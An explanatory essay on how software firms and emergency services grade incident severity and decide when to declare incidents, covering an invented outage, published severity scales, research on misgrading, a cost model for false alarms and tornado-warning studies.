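# Incident commanders and severity declaration: who decides how serious an emergency is, in software, emergency management and AI

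## What an incident is and how technology firms grade its severity

For people who run computer services, an incident is an event that disrupts or threatens a service or people and needs an organised response rather than routine repair. Many technology firms grade each incident's severity on a short numbered scale and put one person in charge of the response. The idea of a single leader comes from outside computing. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, explains that Google's scheme follows the Incident Command System, the American standard for responding to wildfires, earthquakes and similar emergencies. Grading an incident and commanding the response are separate jobs, and anyone planning for emergencies caused by AI systems has to decide who will do each.

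### An invented outage

Larkbill, an imaginary firm, sells online invoicing to 20,000 small businesses. At 02:00 on a Tuesday, it installs an update on one of its databases. At 02:20, a monitor (a program that watches the service) detects that more than 4% of attempts to save an invoice are failing and sends a message to the phone of an engineer named Dana. That message is an alert, a signal from a monitor or a person that something may be wrong. Dana receives it because she is on call, meaning the firm has assigned her to answer alerts at any hour during a set shift.

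So far there is no incident. Some alerts clear by themselves, and Dana could repair a small fault alone. But she finds in the logs that about 1,600 customers, 8% of the total, can read their old invoices but cannot save new ones, and the number is not falling. She types a command into the company's chat program and chooses "SEV-2" from a menu. SEV is short for severity level, a grade for how serious an incident is, and in most technology firms a lower number is worse. Dana has now declared an incident, which means she has stated that one exists at a given level and set off the response the firm has attached to that level.

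At Larkbill a SEV-2 wakes Omar, who becomes the incident commander, the one person who directs the response and assigns the other roles. Omar asks Dana to work on the database and a colleague from customer support to write to customers, and does no repairs himself. Crume and colleagues describe the same division at Google, where an operations lead works on the fault and a communications lead keeps people informed, so that the commander is free to coordinate. By 03:10 Dana suspects the update. Larkbill normally changes its databases one at a time over six hours, with checks in between, but Omar decides to skip the checks and reverse the update at once. By 03:30 customers can save invoices again.

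At 04:15 customer support reports that forty customers have lost invoices that their screens had shown as saved. This is worse than the earlier problem, so Omar has to consider whether to change the severity level. The team recovers what it can, finds the flaw in the update, and closes the incident at 09:00. A week later Dana writes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what the firm will do about it.

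Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* divides the response to an incident like this into five steps: triage, coordination, mitigation, resolution and follow-up. Responders mitigate the harm before they search for its cause. Dana stopped the harm at 03:30 but didn't learn why the update had failed until morning.

Three separate questions came up during the night: how bad the incident was, who was in charge, and who had the authority to declare it. Dana judged how bad it was, and Omar took charge. A rule that Larkbill had written long before gave Dana the right to declare a SEV-2 and gave Omar command once it was declared. Another firm could divide these powers differently. It could let a support clerk declare an incident but not direct anybody, or let a commander run the response but reserve the top grade for an executive.

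Real firms do not all use "alert" and "incident" as Larkbill does. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a distinction at Huawei Cloud much like Larkbill's. An alert notifies the on-call engineer of one abnormal state, and a serious enough alert, or a group of alerts, can escalate to an incident. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) says that at Microsoft, a monitor's report creates an incident record immediately, and engineers give it a severity from 0 (worst) to 4. Somebody later declares an "outage" if the trouble reaches several services or customers. A Microsoft "incident" can therefore be little more than a Larkbill alert, which matters when reading Microsoft's statistics.

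### Three published scales

PagerDuty, which sells software that alerts on-call staff, has published *Severity Levels*, a generic five-grade version of the scale it uses internally.

SEV-1 is for a critical issue that warrants telling the public and the firm's executives. It applies when the system is in a critical state that is hurting many customers, when a function has been badly impaired for so long that the firm has broken its service-level agreement (its promise of reliability to customers), or when the firm learns of a security flaw that exposes customer data. Staff page an incident commander, inform colleagues inside the firm and notify the public.

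SEV-2 is for critical system issues that impair many customers' ability to use the product. Examples include a web application that is unavailable or very slow for most or all users, and a failure in the monitoring that would detect the next major incident. SEV-2 also covers any other event that an employee thinks needs an incident response. A commander also responds to SEV-2 incidents.

SEV-3 covers stability problems and minor effects on customers that need immediate attention. It includes a partial loss of function that doesn't affect most customers, a service with no spare capacity, where one more failure would cause an outage, and anything likely to become a SEV-2 if nobody acts. PagerDuty sends an urgent page to the team that owns the service, and that team drops its other work. A commander joins only if somebody asks for one.

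SEV-4 is for faults that need action but leave customers able to use the product, such as one failed machine in a cluster. These faults trigger a low-urgency page, but fixing them still comes before ordinary tasks. SEV-5 is for cosmetic bugs, which only require a ticket to the system's owner.

The important boundary is the one between SEV-3 and SEV-2. Everything above it is a "major incident" and gets the full response automatically.

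Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, uses fewer grades. Its *Understanding incident severity levels* defines three: critical incidents with very high impact, major incidents with significant impact, and minor incidents with low impact. GitLab, which hosts software projects, uses four, labeled S1 to S4 in its *Incident Management*. The table compares the criteria.

| | PagerDuty | Atlassian | GitLab |
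|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | SEV-1 to SEV-5 | SEV 1 to SEV 3 | S1 to S4 |
| Users affected | SEV-1: a large number, system critical; SEV-2: many; SEV-3: less than a majority | SEV 1: all; SEV 2: a subset | S1: service down; S2: down for some customers |
| Function lost | SEV-2: product unusable or severely slowed; SEV-3: partial loss | SEV 2: a core function significantly impaired | S2: a core function significantly impaired; S3: non-critical features run poorly |
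| Data at risk | SEV-1: a flaw that exposes customer data | SEV 1: data loss or breach of privacy | S1: data loss or confirmed breach |
| Workaround exists | No such criterion | SEV 3 | S4 |
| Automatic page | SEV-1 and SEV-2 to a commander; SEV-3 and SEV-4 to the service team | SEV 1 and SEV 2, at any hour | S1 and S2 |

All three firms grade an incident by how many users it affects and how much they have lost. They also treat customer data separately, so a breach can reach the top grade even if every page still loads. GitLab also grades an incident S1 if it meets a business criterion, "probable or severe damage to the business", even if it doesn't meet the customer criterion, and it can raise the grade of a software vulnerability because the press has noticed it.

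A severity grade combines damage already observed with a forecast of possible harm, in proportions that vary from level to level. PagerDuty's SEV-3 includes services that are working perfectly but have lost their backup. GitLab goes further and grades near misses, which are events that could have caused an incident but did not. Staff open a record for a near miss and give it the severity that the incident would have had.

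PagerDuty says its published definitions are vaguer than its internal ones, and it urges other firms to be specific, preferably by using a percentage of users or accounts. Words like "many" and "a large number" leave engineers a lot of room for interpretation.

Neither PagerDuty nor GitLab requires a senior person to assign the first severity level. Any PagerDuty employee can in effect create a SEV-2 by judging that an event needs a response, and the incident commander decides whether a SEV-3 warrants one. Any GitLab staff member can report an incident and give its severity on the reporting form. Incident managers and on-call engineers can then use GitLab's table of definitions as a guide to the correct level. Both firms tell staff who are unsure to choose the higher level.

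Changing the level takes more care, since staff might lower it if the first estimate was wrong or if the repair is going well. GitLab wants staff to adjust the level as information comes in, but the level must reflect the incident's maximum impact, even after the repair. Facebook's three levels also record a "high watermark", according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), and engineers never lower a level to show progress. Under either company's rule, Omar could correct a mistaken SEV-2 to a SEV-3, but he could not lower the Larkbill outage to a SEV-3 at 03:30 merely because customers could save invoices again.

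### What a level sets off

An incident's grade affects how a firm responds, including whether it wakes staff at night. Atlassian pages on-call staff at any hour for SEV 1 and SEV 2 and leaves SEV 3 for the working day. GitLab pages its on-call engineer automatically for S1 and S2 only; anyone who reports an S3 and wants help has to request it with a separate command. Upgrading an incident from S3 to S1 automatically pages the engineer, the incident manager and the communications manager. GitLab also tells its engineers not to spend weekends on S3 and S4 incidents. If a minor fault recurs so often that it needs weekend work, staff combine the occurrences into a single S2.

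The level also affects who is told about the incident. For every S1 at GitLab, a senior member of the infrastructure department posts to a channel for the chief technology officer when the incident opens, at each significant change of status, and when it ends. There is no fixed interval between these updates. For customers, GitLab wants a public notice within an hour for any incident that lasts more than five minutes.

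PagerDuty requires a postmortem after every SEV-1 and SEV-2 incident, according to its page *Postmortem Process*. GitLab requires a review after every S1 and S2 incident, but reviews of less severe incidents are optional.

A higher grade also lets people do things that the firm would otherwise forbid. PagerDuty tells its staff, "You are able to take more risky moves to resolve a higher severity issue." The reason is presumably that a restart that might destroy ten minutes of customers' work is not worth the risk to fix a misplaced logo, but may be when nobody can use the product. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, says its commanders make a similar judgement when they decide whether to bypass the normal safety checks on a software release. They weigh how safe the fix seems against the severity of the impact, as Omar did at 03:10.

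GitLab's rules, for example, let the on-call engineer block customers' accounts without asking anyone during an S1 or S2 that affects users widely. An active S1 or S2 also restricts other staff by automatically halting new software deployments and changes to feature switches. So when Dana chose "SEV-2" from a menu, she described a database fault, woke a colleague, committed the firm to a written review and loosened the rules on what the two of them could do next. People who dispute whether an incident is "really" a SEV-2 may be disagreeing about any of these.

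### Severity, priority and capability

Atlassian distinguishes severity, which measures impact, from priority, which measures urgency. The two usually go together, but Atlassian gives two cases where they do not. A spelling mistake in the headline of a firm's home page has low severity because it harms no function, but the firm may want it fixed within minutes because it is embarrassing. A bug that crashes an application has high severity for the users it affects, but if they are only 0.05% of all users, other work may reasonably come first. Atlassian says that it relies mainly on priority, because staff use it to decide what to do next, and treats severity as one of the factors that determine priority.

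The crashing application also shows a weakness in single-number scales. Its severity is high by how badly it affects each user but low by how many users it affects, and a firm has to decide how to combine the two. Time of day complicates grading in a similar way. Atlassian asks whether a total failure at three in the morning, in a service that hardly anyone uses at that hour, deserves the same grade as a failure at noon, and leaves each firm to decide.

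In AI, incident severity can be confused with capability thresholds, which some developers use to grade models by what they could do. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has thresholds called "High" and "Critical", and GitLab uses the same words for its S2 and S1 incidents. Incident severity describes an event rather than a model, so a model may remain at "Critical" for months while nothing goes wrong, and a very limited model can cause a severe incident, for instance by deleting a customer's records. A model crossing a threshold may be a good reason to watch it closely or to take an alert about it more seriously, but the person on call can't tell from the threshold how bad a particular event is.

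### One outage on two scales

Two careful engineers could grade the same incident differently under PagerDuty's published scale. Suppose that Larkbill had adopted it word for word. At 02:30, some 8% of customers cannot save invoices. This is a partial loss of function that leaves most customers unaffected, so it fits SEV-3. But 1,600 businesses might also count as "many customers", the wording for SEV-2, and PagerDuty's rule for doubtful cases would then raise the grade.

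Atlassian's scale leaves much less to argue about. The service has failed for a subset of customers, and saving an invoice is surely a core function of invoicing software. Either fact makes the outage a SEV 2.

The gap widens at 04:15, when support discovers that forty customers have lost invoices. Atlassian lists customer data loss under SEV 1, with no minimum number of customers, so the outage moves to the top of its scale. GitLab's scale gives the same grades as Atlassian's, S2 at first and then S1. PagerDuty lists the exposure of customer data under SEV-1 but not its loss, so on a strict reading the outage remains a SEV-3. Atlassian and PagerDuty may differ because Atlassian stores its customers' work, while PagerDuty mainly passes on their alerts.

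With a SEV-3, Larkbill's database team would have received an urgent page, but neither an incident commander nor a postmortem for the vanished invoices would have been required. A sensible engineer would no doubt have used PagerDuty's open-ended entry to raise the grade anyway, but she would have relied mostly on her own judgment, with little guidance from the definitions.

A count of SEV-1 incidents at one firm therefore cannot be compared with a count at another. Researchers who want to compare firms have had to build their own measure. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of availability data on web, cloud and gaming services, converts three incompatible records of severity to a scale from 0 to 1: the operator's own grade, the number of user complaints, and the number of users online. Complaint counts above the 95th percentile become 1, and those below the 5th become 0. This makes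 the numbers usable together, but it defines a severe failure as one that is unusual for its own source.

### How often the grade is wrong

Judging that an incident was misgraded requires a better grade to compare it with, and an independent one rarely exists. Researchers usually rely on the firm's own later judgment instead. *Towards Intelligent Incident Management*, by Zhuangbin Chen, Kang and colleagues (2020), took this approach with more than two years of incident tickets from six core Microsoft services, including networking, storage and databases. If staff later raised an incident's severity, the researchers counted it as a failure that had not been correctly identified at the start. They found such cases in all six services, most of all in networking, and called false detection "ubiquitous".

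The paper does not give a rate for how often the first grade was too low, because Microsoft's policy allowed only relative numbers. Readers can rank the services but cannot tell whether this happened in one incident out of a hundred or one out of five. The measure also misses every incident that staff graded too high, and it includes some that were graded fairly at the time and then grew. One case in the paper seems to be of the second kind. A firmware upgrade accidentally switched off a component that speeds up writing to disk. At first few machines had the upgrade and the system tolerated the loss, so an engineer could accurately have called the fault minor. As more machines received the upgrade, delays accumulated until the service failed, affecting about 10,000 accounts.

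Zhuangbin Chen and colleagues also offer evidence on why early grades go wrong. Severity depends mainly on which customers an incident affects, and this is hard to find out in a large cloud system. A storage team, for example, may not know which other services depend on a given machine. The researchers measured how long it took, in high-impact incidents, to tell every affected service about a failure. For most services, this took about as long as stopping the harm. For data centre management, it took considerably longer: 17.9 units, compared with 11.0 to stop the harm, where one unit is the shortest time in the comparison. Staff were therefore often repairing the fault before they knew its full extent, and any severity level they had chosen by then was partly a guess.

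*How Incidental are the Incidents?* (Junjie Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of 18 online services at Microsoft, provides evidence of errors in the other direction. For many incidents, engineers found the cause and then declined to fix it with high priority. The researchers call these "incidental incidents" and judge them significant in both number and cost. They trained a neural network on past records to predict which incidents would fall into this group. Its area under the curve, a measure on which guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, was 0.808; the best rival method averaged 0.624. The records therefore contained a fair amount of information about which incidents would prove trivial, but the predictions were not accurate enough to justify ignoring an incident.

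Some incidents are graded wrongly because an automated monitor applies a fixed rule. At Microsoft, one monitor raises a high-severity incident whenever a service's failure rate exceeds 4% over an hour. Yinfang Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe this rule in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* and note that a lower threshold or a shorter period would make the monitor more sensitive but probably add false alarms. They compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with incidents in its other cloud services. Of the incidents that monitors detected, 11.0% were false alarms in the AI services and 3.8% elsewhere. People rather than monitors detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% elsewhere, partly because existing monitors were poor at noticing that a model had begun to give bad answers. These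 figures are about detecting incidents rather than grading them, but they suggest that in a young technology more of the grading will start from somebody's complaint, with less measurement behind it. The data all come from one company and end in early 2024.

Yang and colleagues examined over 4 million alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud and listed "misleading severity" among six common defects. An alert graded too high wastes the engineer's time, and one graded too low may go unread. Of the 18 on-call engineers they surveyed, 16 agreed that the defect affects their work. They add that a correct grade can become too high if engineers make the system better at tolerating the fault but don't update the rule that assigns the grade.

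The largest figure for disagreement over severity comes from a neighbouring field, cloud security. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (2026) concerns weaknesses detected by a vendor's scanner. The vendor gives a particular weakness the same severity wherever it occurs. An AI agent investigated 9,967 findings that the vendor had graded "high", and it lowered 58.5% of them, raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged. The most common reason for lowering a grade was that the weak component was not attached to anything, and the next was that nobody could reach it from the internet. These percentages should not be applied to incidents, because the findings are potential harms, a single AI agent did the regrading, and no record of actual attacks exists to check its judgements against. Its reasons are still persuasive, because the danger of a weakness depends on where it is, and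 a grade fixed in advance for the whole category cannot take that into account.

Verica, the company behind a public database of incident reports known as VOID, found no correlation between an incident's severity and its duration. VOID (2022) held nearly 10,000 reports from close to 600 organisations, and had begun recording severity that year. The studies of Microsoft help to explain the result. In the web service that Zhuangbin Chen and colleagues examined, low-severity incidents took about forty times as long to fix as high-severity ones (at the 90th percentile, a level that all but the slowest tenth stay under), because engineers had left the trivial ones for automatic routines to clear. Yinfang Chen and colleagues report the same pattern in the AI services, where low-severity incidents stayed open longest. Duration can still carry some information about severity within a single firm,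 since critical incidents took longest of all in five of Zhuangbin Chen's six services. But the label helps to determine how quickly people respond, which in turn affects how long the incident lasts. A short SEV-1 may have been as serious as its grade and ended quickly because many people worked on it. The lack of a correlation in VOID is therefore a reason not to use duration as a stand-in for severity, but only weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

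### Why staff grade up or down

Part of the error comes from honest uncertainty. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean, in the context of incidents* reports that in almost every group the firm has studied, experienced engineers said their own sense of an incident's severity could swing wildly during it. But when a severity label has consequences, people also have reason to choose the label that brings the consequences they want.

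One reason people grade an incident higher is to get help. Honeycomb, another seller of monitoring software, describes an engineer who knows that no customer has noticed anything yet, but declares a higher severity because a coming threat needs people from across the company. This is hard to call dishonest, since the official scales allow for harm that has not happened yet. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone’s favorite workaround* describes two less innocent cases, in which nothing is down. A manager declares a Sev-2 to move a problem to the top of another team's queue, and an account team declares one to get engineers for a demonstration to a big prospective customer. Each of these people has noticed that the incident process is the fastest way to get attention, and others copy them when it works.

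A high severity rating can also bring longer-term rewards. Some organisations, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs, use an incident's severity to set deadlines for the resulting repairs, and a record of severe incidents can help an engineering manager argue for more staff.

Engineers also have reasons to understate severity. According to Honeycomb, an engineer who expects an easy fix may do so to keep other departments out and to avoid starting a process that will slow the work at first. Others hold back because they want to be very sure before they start the full response. Some want to avoid scrutiny. *Why Severity Is Broken at Most Companies*, a post on the blog techfordev, warns that pressure to avoid postmortems produces "fake SEV-4s". A blog post is weak evidence for such a serious charge, but the rules at PagerDuty and GitLab do create the incentive. An engineer who grades an incident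 SEV-3 instead of SEV-2 may avoid a compulsory postmortem, possibly of her own mistake.

These accounts come from practitioners and vendors, none of whom count how often incidents are misgraded. It is also unclear whether grades are more often too high or too low. That probably depends on whether a firm is quicker to reward people for raising the alarm or to make them answer for it. techfordev recommends a monthly review of every SEV-1 and SEV-2, any incident that should have been graded one level higher or lower, and the average time taken to reach the right grade. A firm that published such a record would show how often the first grade is wrong and in which direction, which Microsoft withheld.

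## Declaring early and downgrading later

Engineers have to give an incident a severity level even when they are unsure how serious it is, and technology firms that publish advice on this mostly tell them not to wait for certainty. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of the company's workbook for engineers, lists "Declare incidents early and often" among its basic principles. PagerDuty's rule, headed "Always Assume The Worst", is that staff who are unsure whether an incident is a SEV-2 or a SEV-1 should treat it as a SEV-1 and leave any debate about the level for the postmortem.

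Google's *Managing Incidents* gives three tests that one of the company's teams uses to decide when to declare an incident. The team declares one if the fix needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved the problem. None of the tests requires an estimate of the damage. Dana's outage at Larkbill was visible to customers at 02:20, so it met the second test before she had opened the logs. Google reasons that declaring early and closing the incident after a simple fix is less trouble than setting up a full response hours into a growing problem.

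### Thirteen days without a declaration

Google uses a fault in Google Home, its voice-operated speaker, to show the harm in waiting to declare an incident. At 11:48 a.m. on Monday 22 May 2017, the developer on call noticed that the devices were fetching speaker-recognition files, which help them tell users' voices apart, every 30 minutes instead of once a day. The cause was a new version of the software, which 25% of users had by then. The developer stopped the release and filed a bug report, which a colleague mistakenly linked to a different, known bug. The team accepted that explanation, asked for a temporary increase in the quota (the limit on requests to the servers) and resumed the release.

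By Wednesday 31 May half of all users had the new version, and customers were complaining that the device answered every command with an error message. The team asked for more quota, the complaints stopped by Thursday, and the release continued. The new version reached everybody on Saturday 3 June, when few developers were at work, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. Support staff received calls, tweets and Reddit posts but did not give the bug the highest priority until Sunday, and even then nobody declared an incident. At 3:33 p.m. on Sunday a manager raised the quota again and the errors stopped, 13 days, 3 hours and 45 minutes after the first sign.

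If the test is whether customers could see the problem, the team should have declared an incident by 31 May, more than four days before the end. Google believes that a declaration would have brought together the device and server developers, who had been misunderstanding each other, and that they would have found the cause sooner. That is plausible, but Google also faults the team for resuming the release before it knew the cause and for letting the release run into a weekend. Correcting either mistake might have spared users the worst of the problem even without a declaration.

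### The argument and its threshold

The case for declaring early rests on premises that its advocates seldom write out:

1. The sooner an organised response starts, the smaller the loss.
2. Declaring an incident that turns out to be nothing costs little.
3. Staff can lower the level once they know more.
4. Therefore, staff who are in doubt should declare, and should choose the higher level.

How much doubt is too much depends on the amounts at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real, *C* the cost of a needless declaration, *L* the loss that an early response avoids, and *r* the chance that responders act on the declaration. Assume that declaring a real incident also costs *C*. If staff stay silent, the firm can expect to lose *pL*. If they declare, it pays *C* for certain, and it still loses *L* whenever the incident is real and the responders fail to act, which adds *p*(1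 − *r*)*L*. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose a needless declaration costs Larkbill $5,000 (ten people for five hours at $100 an hour each), and an early response to a real incident saves $250,000. If responders always act, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 2%. When staff declare exactly at the threshold, 98% of their declarations are false. This is not a sign of bad judgement, because a hundred such declarations cost $500,000 and the two real incidents among them save the same amount. If responders have learned from false alarms to ignore half of all declarations, *r* falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 4%.

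The model comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists often value a probability forecast by imagining a user who can pay *C* to avoid a possible loss *L*. This user does best to pay whenever the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith (2004) show in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that even perfect probability forecasts will then produce many false alarms.

People who use weather forecasts pay *C* only if they heed the warning. A fruit grower who ignores a frost warning risks the crop but saves the heating bill. If a fixed share of growers ignores every warning, total heating costs and the crop losses prevented fall by the same proportion, so the threshold stays at *C*/*L*. Dividing by *r* is correct only if the whole cost is incurred on declaration. Larkbill is between the two cases, because a page wakes Omar whether or not he gets up, but he spends the next few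 hours on the incident only if he does.

Roulston and Smith go further and let the rate of compliance depend on the threshold. A forecaster who warns at lower probabilities issues more false alarms, and fewer people act on the next warning. This is a reason to set the threshold above the simple ratio. A declaration made exactly at the break-even point has no net benefit on average, so staff lose nothing by skipping it, and each false alarm they avoid makes responders slightly more likely to act on the remaining declarations.

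This effect can outweigh the gain from catching more incidents. Suppose that in one year Larkbill's staff see 20 events with a 50% chance of being real and 100 with a 3% chance. If they declare only the 20, they catch ten real incidents and the firm gains $2.4 million after costs. If they also declare the 100, all of which exceed the 2% threshold, they catch three more, and with *r* still at 1 the gain rises to $2.65 million. But 107 of the 120 declarations are now false. If that lowers *r* to 0.9, the gain falls to $2.325 million, less than if they had declared only the 20. Using 0.9 in the formula raises the threshold only to 2.2%, so the 100 events still pass, because the formula evaluates each declaration separately and omits its effect on later ones.

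### What an early start gains

Google claims in both chapters that organised incident management shortens outages, but publishes no figures. Any figures would need careful interpretation, because formally managed incidents differ from those handled by ordinary means.

The workbook's other cases are mixed. One involves a Google service that runs customers' software on clusters, or groups of machines. The on-call engineer was paged at 6:41 a.m., confirmed that customers in Europe could not create new clusters, and declared an incident at 7:06. Despite this early declaration, the errors lasted until 12:11 p.m. Google criticises the responders for investigating separately for the first two hours, because nobody had organised them, and for having no quick remedy. With a tool for restoring the last good version of the software, they could have ended the outage by 10 a.m., before they fully understood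 it.

PagerDuty had its own case on 6 October 2017. At 7:53 p.m. an engineer learned that the company's internal clock servers were drifting. A second team received alerts at 8:20 and a third at 9:17, but nobody declared a major incident until 9:49. Under Google's test of whether a second team is needed, the declaration was up to 89 minutes late. Responders made the change that fixed the servers at 5:33 the next morning. Declaring earlier might have brought the fix forward by 89 minutes or hardly at all. Customers barely noticed the problem.

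Starting sooner can even do harm. Black and Ashley (2011) cite earlier research which found that tornado warnings reduced casualties when they gave up to about 15 minutes of notice, but that longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all. One possible reason is that people who see no tornado soon after a warning conclude that it was false. An engineer called to a fault before it affects anyone may also lose interest too early.

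*L* is therefore smaller than the damage an incident causes. It includes only the damage that an earlier start would have prevented, which may be close to zero if no remedy is available.

### What false alarms cost

A false declaration takes up people's time. During Google's cluster outage, 41 people appeared in the chat channel, and responders summoned on-call staff from six teams. That incident was real, but a false one that looked as serious would draw as many people until somebody called it off. Warnings to the public take up far more time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when forecasters warned whole counties at once.

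Google finds that skill at managing incidents fades quickly without use, and its workbook suggests treating minor problems as major ones for practice. If this practice replaces a drill that a firm would have paid for, the saving offsets part of the $5,000.

The more serious worry is that people stop responding. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appeared in the place and time the warning covered. This share, the false-alarm ratio, varies across the country. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed how tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 varied with the ratio, using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The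 effect persisted when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that the national decline in the ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

These are large effects, but they do not imply that forecasters should warn less. Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice prevented about as many casualties as false alarms caused, so the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other. American forecasters have since raised their threshold for warnings, which has brought fewer false alarms but more missed storms, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the forecasters, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond.

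Casualty figures are indirect evidence because they don't record how people responded to warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take any protective action and less likely to shelter. The correlation with sheltering was weak, at −0.196, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Most areas had a ratio above 50%, yet 64.8% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and their ratings did not predict their behaviour. False alarms that people hardly notice seem unlikely to discourage them from sheltering. Something else about the counties with higher ratios may explain part of the result, and the researchers urge "significant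 caution".

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such relation in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The surveys were large, but an effect would have been hard to detect because they covered few places with fairly reliable warnings for comparison. The average ratio in these counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent tornado warning had been false.

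Research on floods in Japan is also unsettled. In *Does flood early warning performance affect flood damage?*, Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2026) examined 127 municipalities in the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where earlier warnings had more often been false. Two surveys had different results on whether people act differently when they believe false alarms are frequent. In *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025) surveyed 419 residents of Chiba and found that this belief had no significant effect on what people did during a storm in 2023. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu and found that those who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate. Respondents'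 beliefs about how often false alarms occurred were not significantly related to the actual record.

Experiments avoid the problem of differences between places, though participants have less at stake. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one by LeClerc and Joslyn, in which participants received advice on whether to salt against freezing temperatures. When 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false, rather than 29 of 45, participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as counterevidence, because reducing false alarms below the usual rate did not significantly improve compliance.

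Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) ran a larger test in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. They gave 2,000 British residents 500 points, worth real money, in each of ten rounds and asked how much they would pay for protection against an extreme season. Some saw accurate forecasts, in which about 28% of warnings were expected to be false. Others saw forecasts that the researchers had skewed to raise that share to about 57%. In the last round, people who received a warning offered an average of 330 points after accurate forecasts and 305 after skewed ones, a drop of nearly 8%. The effect was small but lasting, and false alarms in the first three rounds affected the final offer about as much as those in the three rounds just before it.

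The 8% cannot simply replace *r*, because it concerns willingness to pay rather than the chance of acting. It does make the fall to 0.5 in the worked example look pessimistic. But even a small fall can matter, since in Larkbill's imaginary year, declaring the doubtful events stops being worthwhile once *r* drops below about 0.92.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also found that participants responded much more strongly to the probability stated in the forecast than to the system's record of errors, which suggests a possible remedy. An engineer could state the probability when declaring an incident, as in "SEV-2, perhaps one chance in ten that customers are losing data", so that colleagues who find nothing wrong have no reason to feel misled.

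### Engineers as an audience

On-call engineers are paid to answer pages, and their employer can see whether they did, which should keep *r* higher than it is among the public during tornado warnings. But the same few engineers receive every page, and they soon learn which ones were pointless. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning was a false alarm, whereas an engineer has probably written up the most recent false alarms.

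The evidence for "alert fatigue" in software is weaker than the confident talk about it suggests. Huawei's engineers complained about misleading severity, but their complaints are opinions about alerts rather than measurements of missed ones. Microsoft's false-alarm rates, even in its AI services, are far below those in the tornado research. They would be much higher if staff declared incidents at a probability of 2%.

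*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of people who work with automatic alarms, distinguishes compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). False alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. Engineers at a firm that declares early may therefore be slow to answer pages but seldom feel a need to check a quiet system themselves.

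Delay is also easy to overlook if *r* counts only whether people act. Nautilus, a science magazine, interviewed a resident of Carnation, a town whose evacuation siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake. If it sounded again, she said, "I would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real". She might still leave, but a late response loses most of the intended benefit of an early declaration.

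### Bringing the level down

Advice on raising a severity level is more specific than advice on lowering one. PagerDuty's page on severity has a rule for choosing the higher level but none for lowering it. It leaves that question to the postmortem, after the firm has already mounted the higher-level response.

GitLab and Facebook keep an incident's severity at the highest level it reached, which makes sense for a record, but the firm then needs another way to send people home. In practice, closing the incident achieves most of what downgrading is meant to achieve. In the clock-server case, PagerDuty's commander ended the response at 6:13 a.m., forty minutes after the fix, once the on-call engineers had confirmed that each service had recovered. Google warns that if nobody calls off a response, people assume the incident is still going on.

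People who gain from a high severity level will resist lowering it. A manager who declares a Sev-2 to get to the top of another team's queue wants it to stay a Sev-2 until the work is done. Fear of blame also discourages downgrading. If someone lowers the level and the fault returns, everyone knows who made the decision. If the level stays too high, several colleagues each lose an hour, and it is harder to blame anyone.

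Slow downgrading raises the threshold for declaring. If a declared level costs Larkbill $1,000 an hour, *C* is $5,000 only if somebody ends the response after five hours. If the response runs for fifty hours, *C* is $50,000 and, with *r* at 1, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. Staff who know that levels rarely come down have good reason to be slower to raise them.

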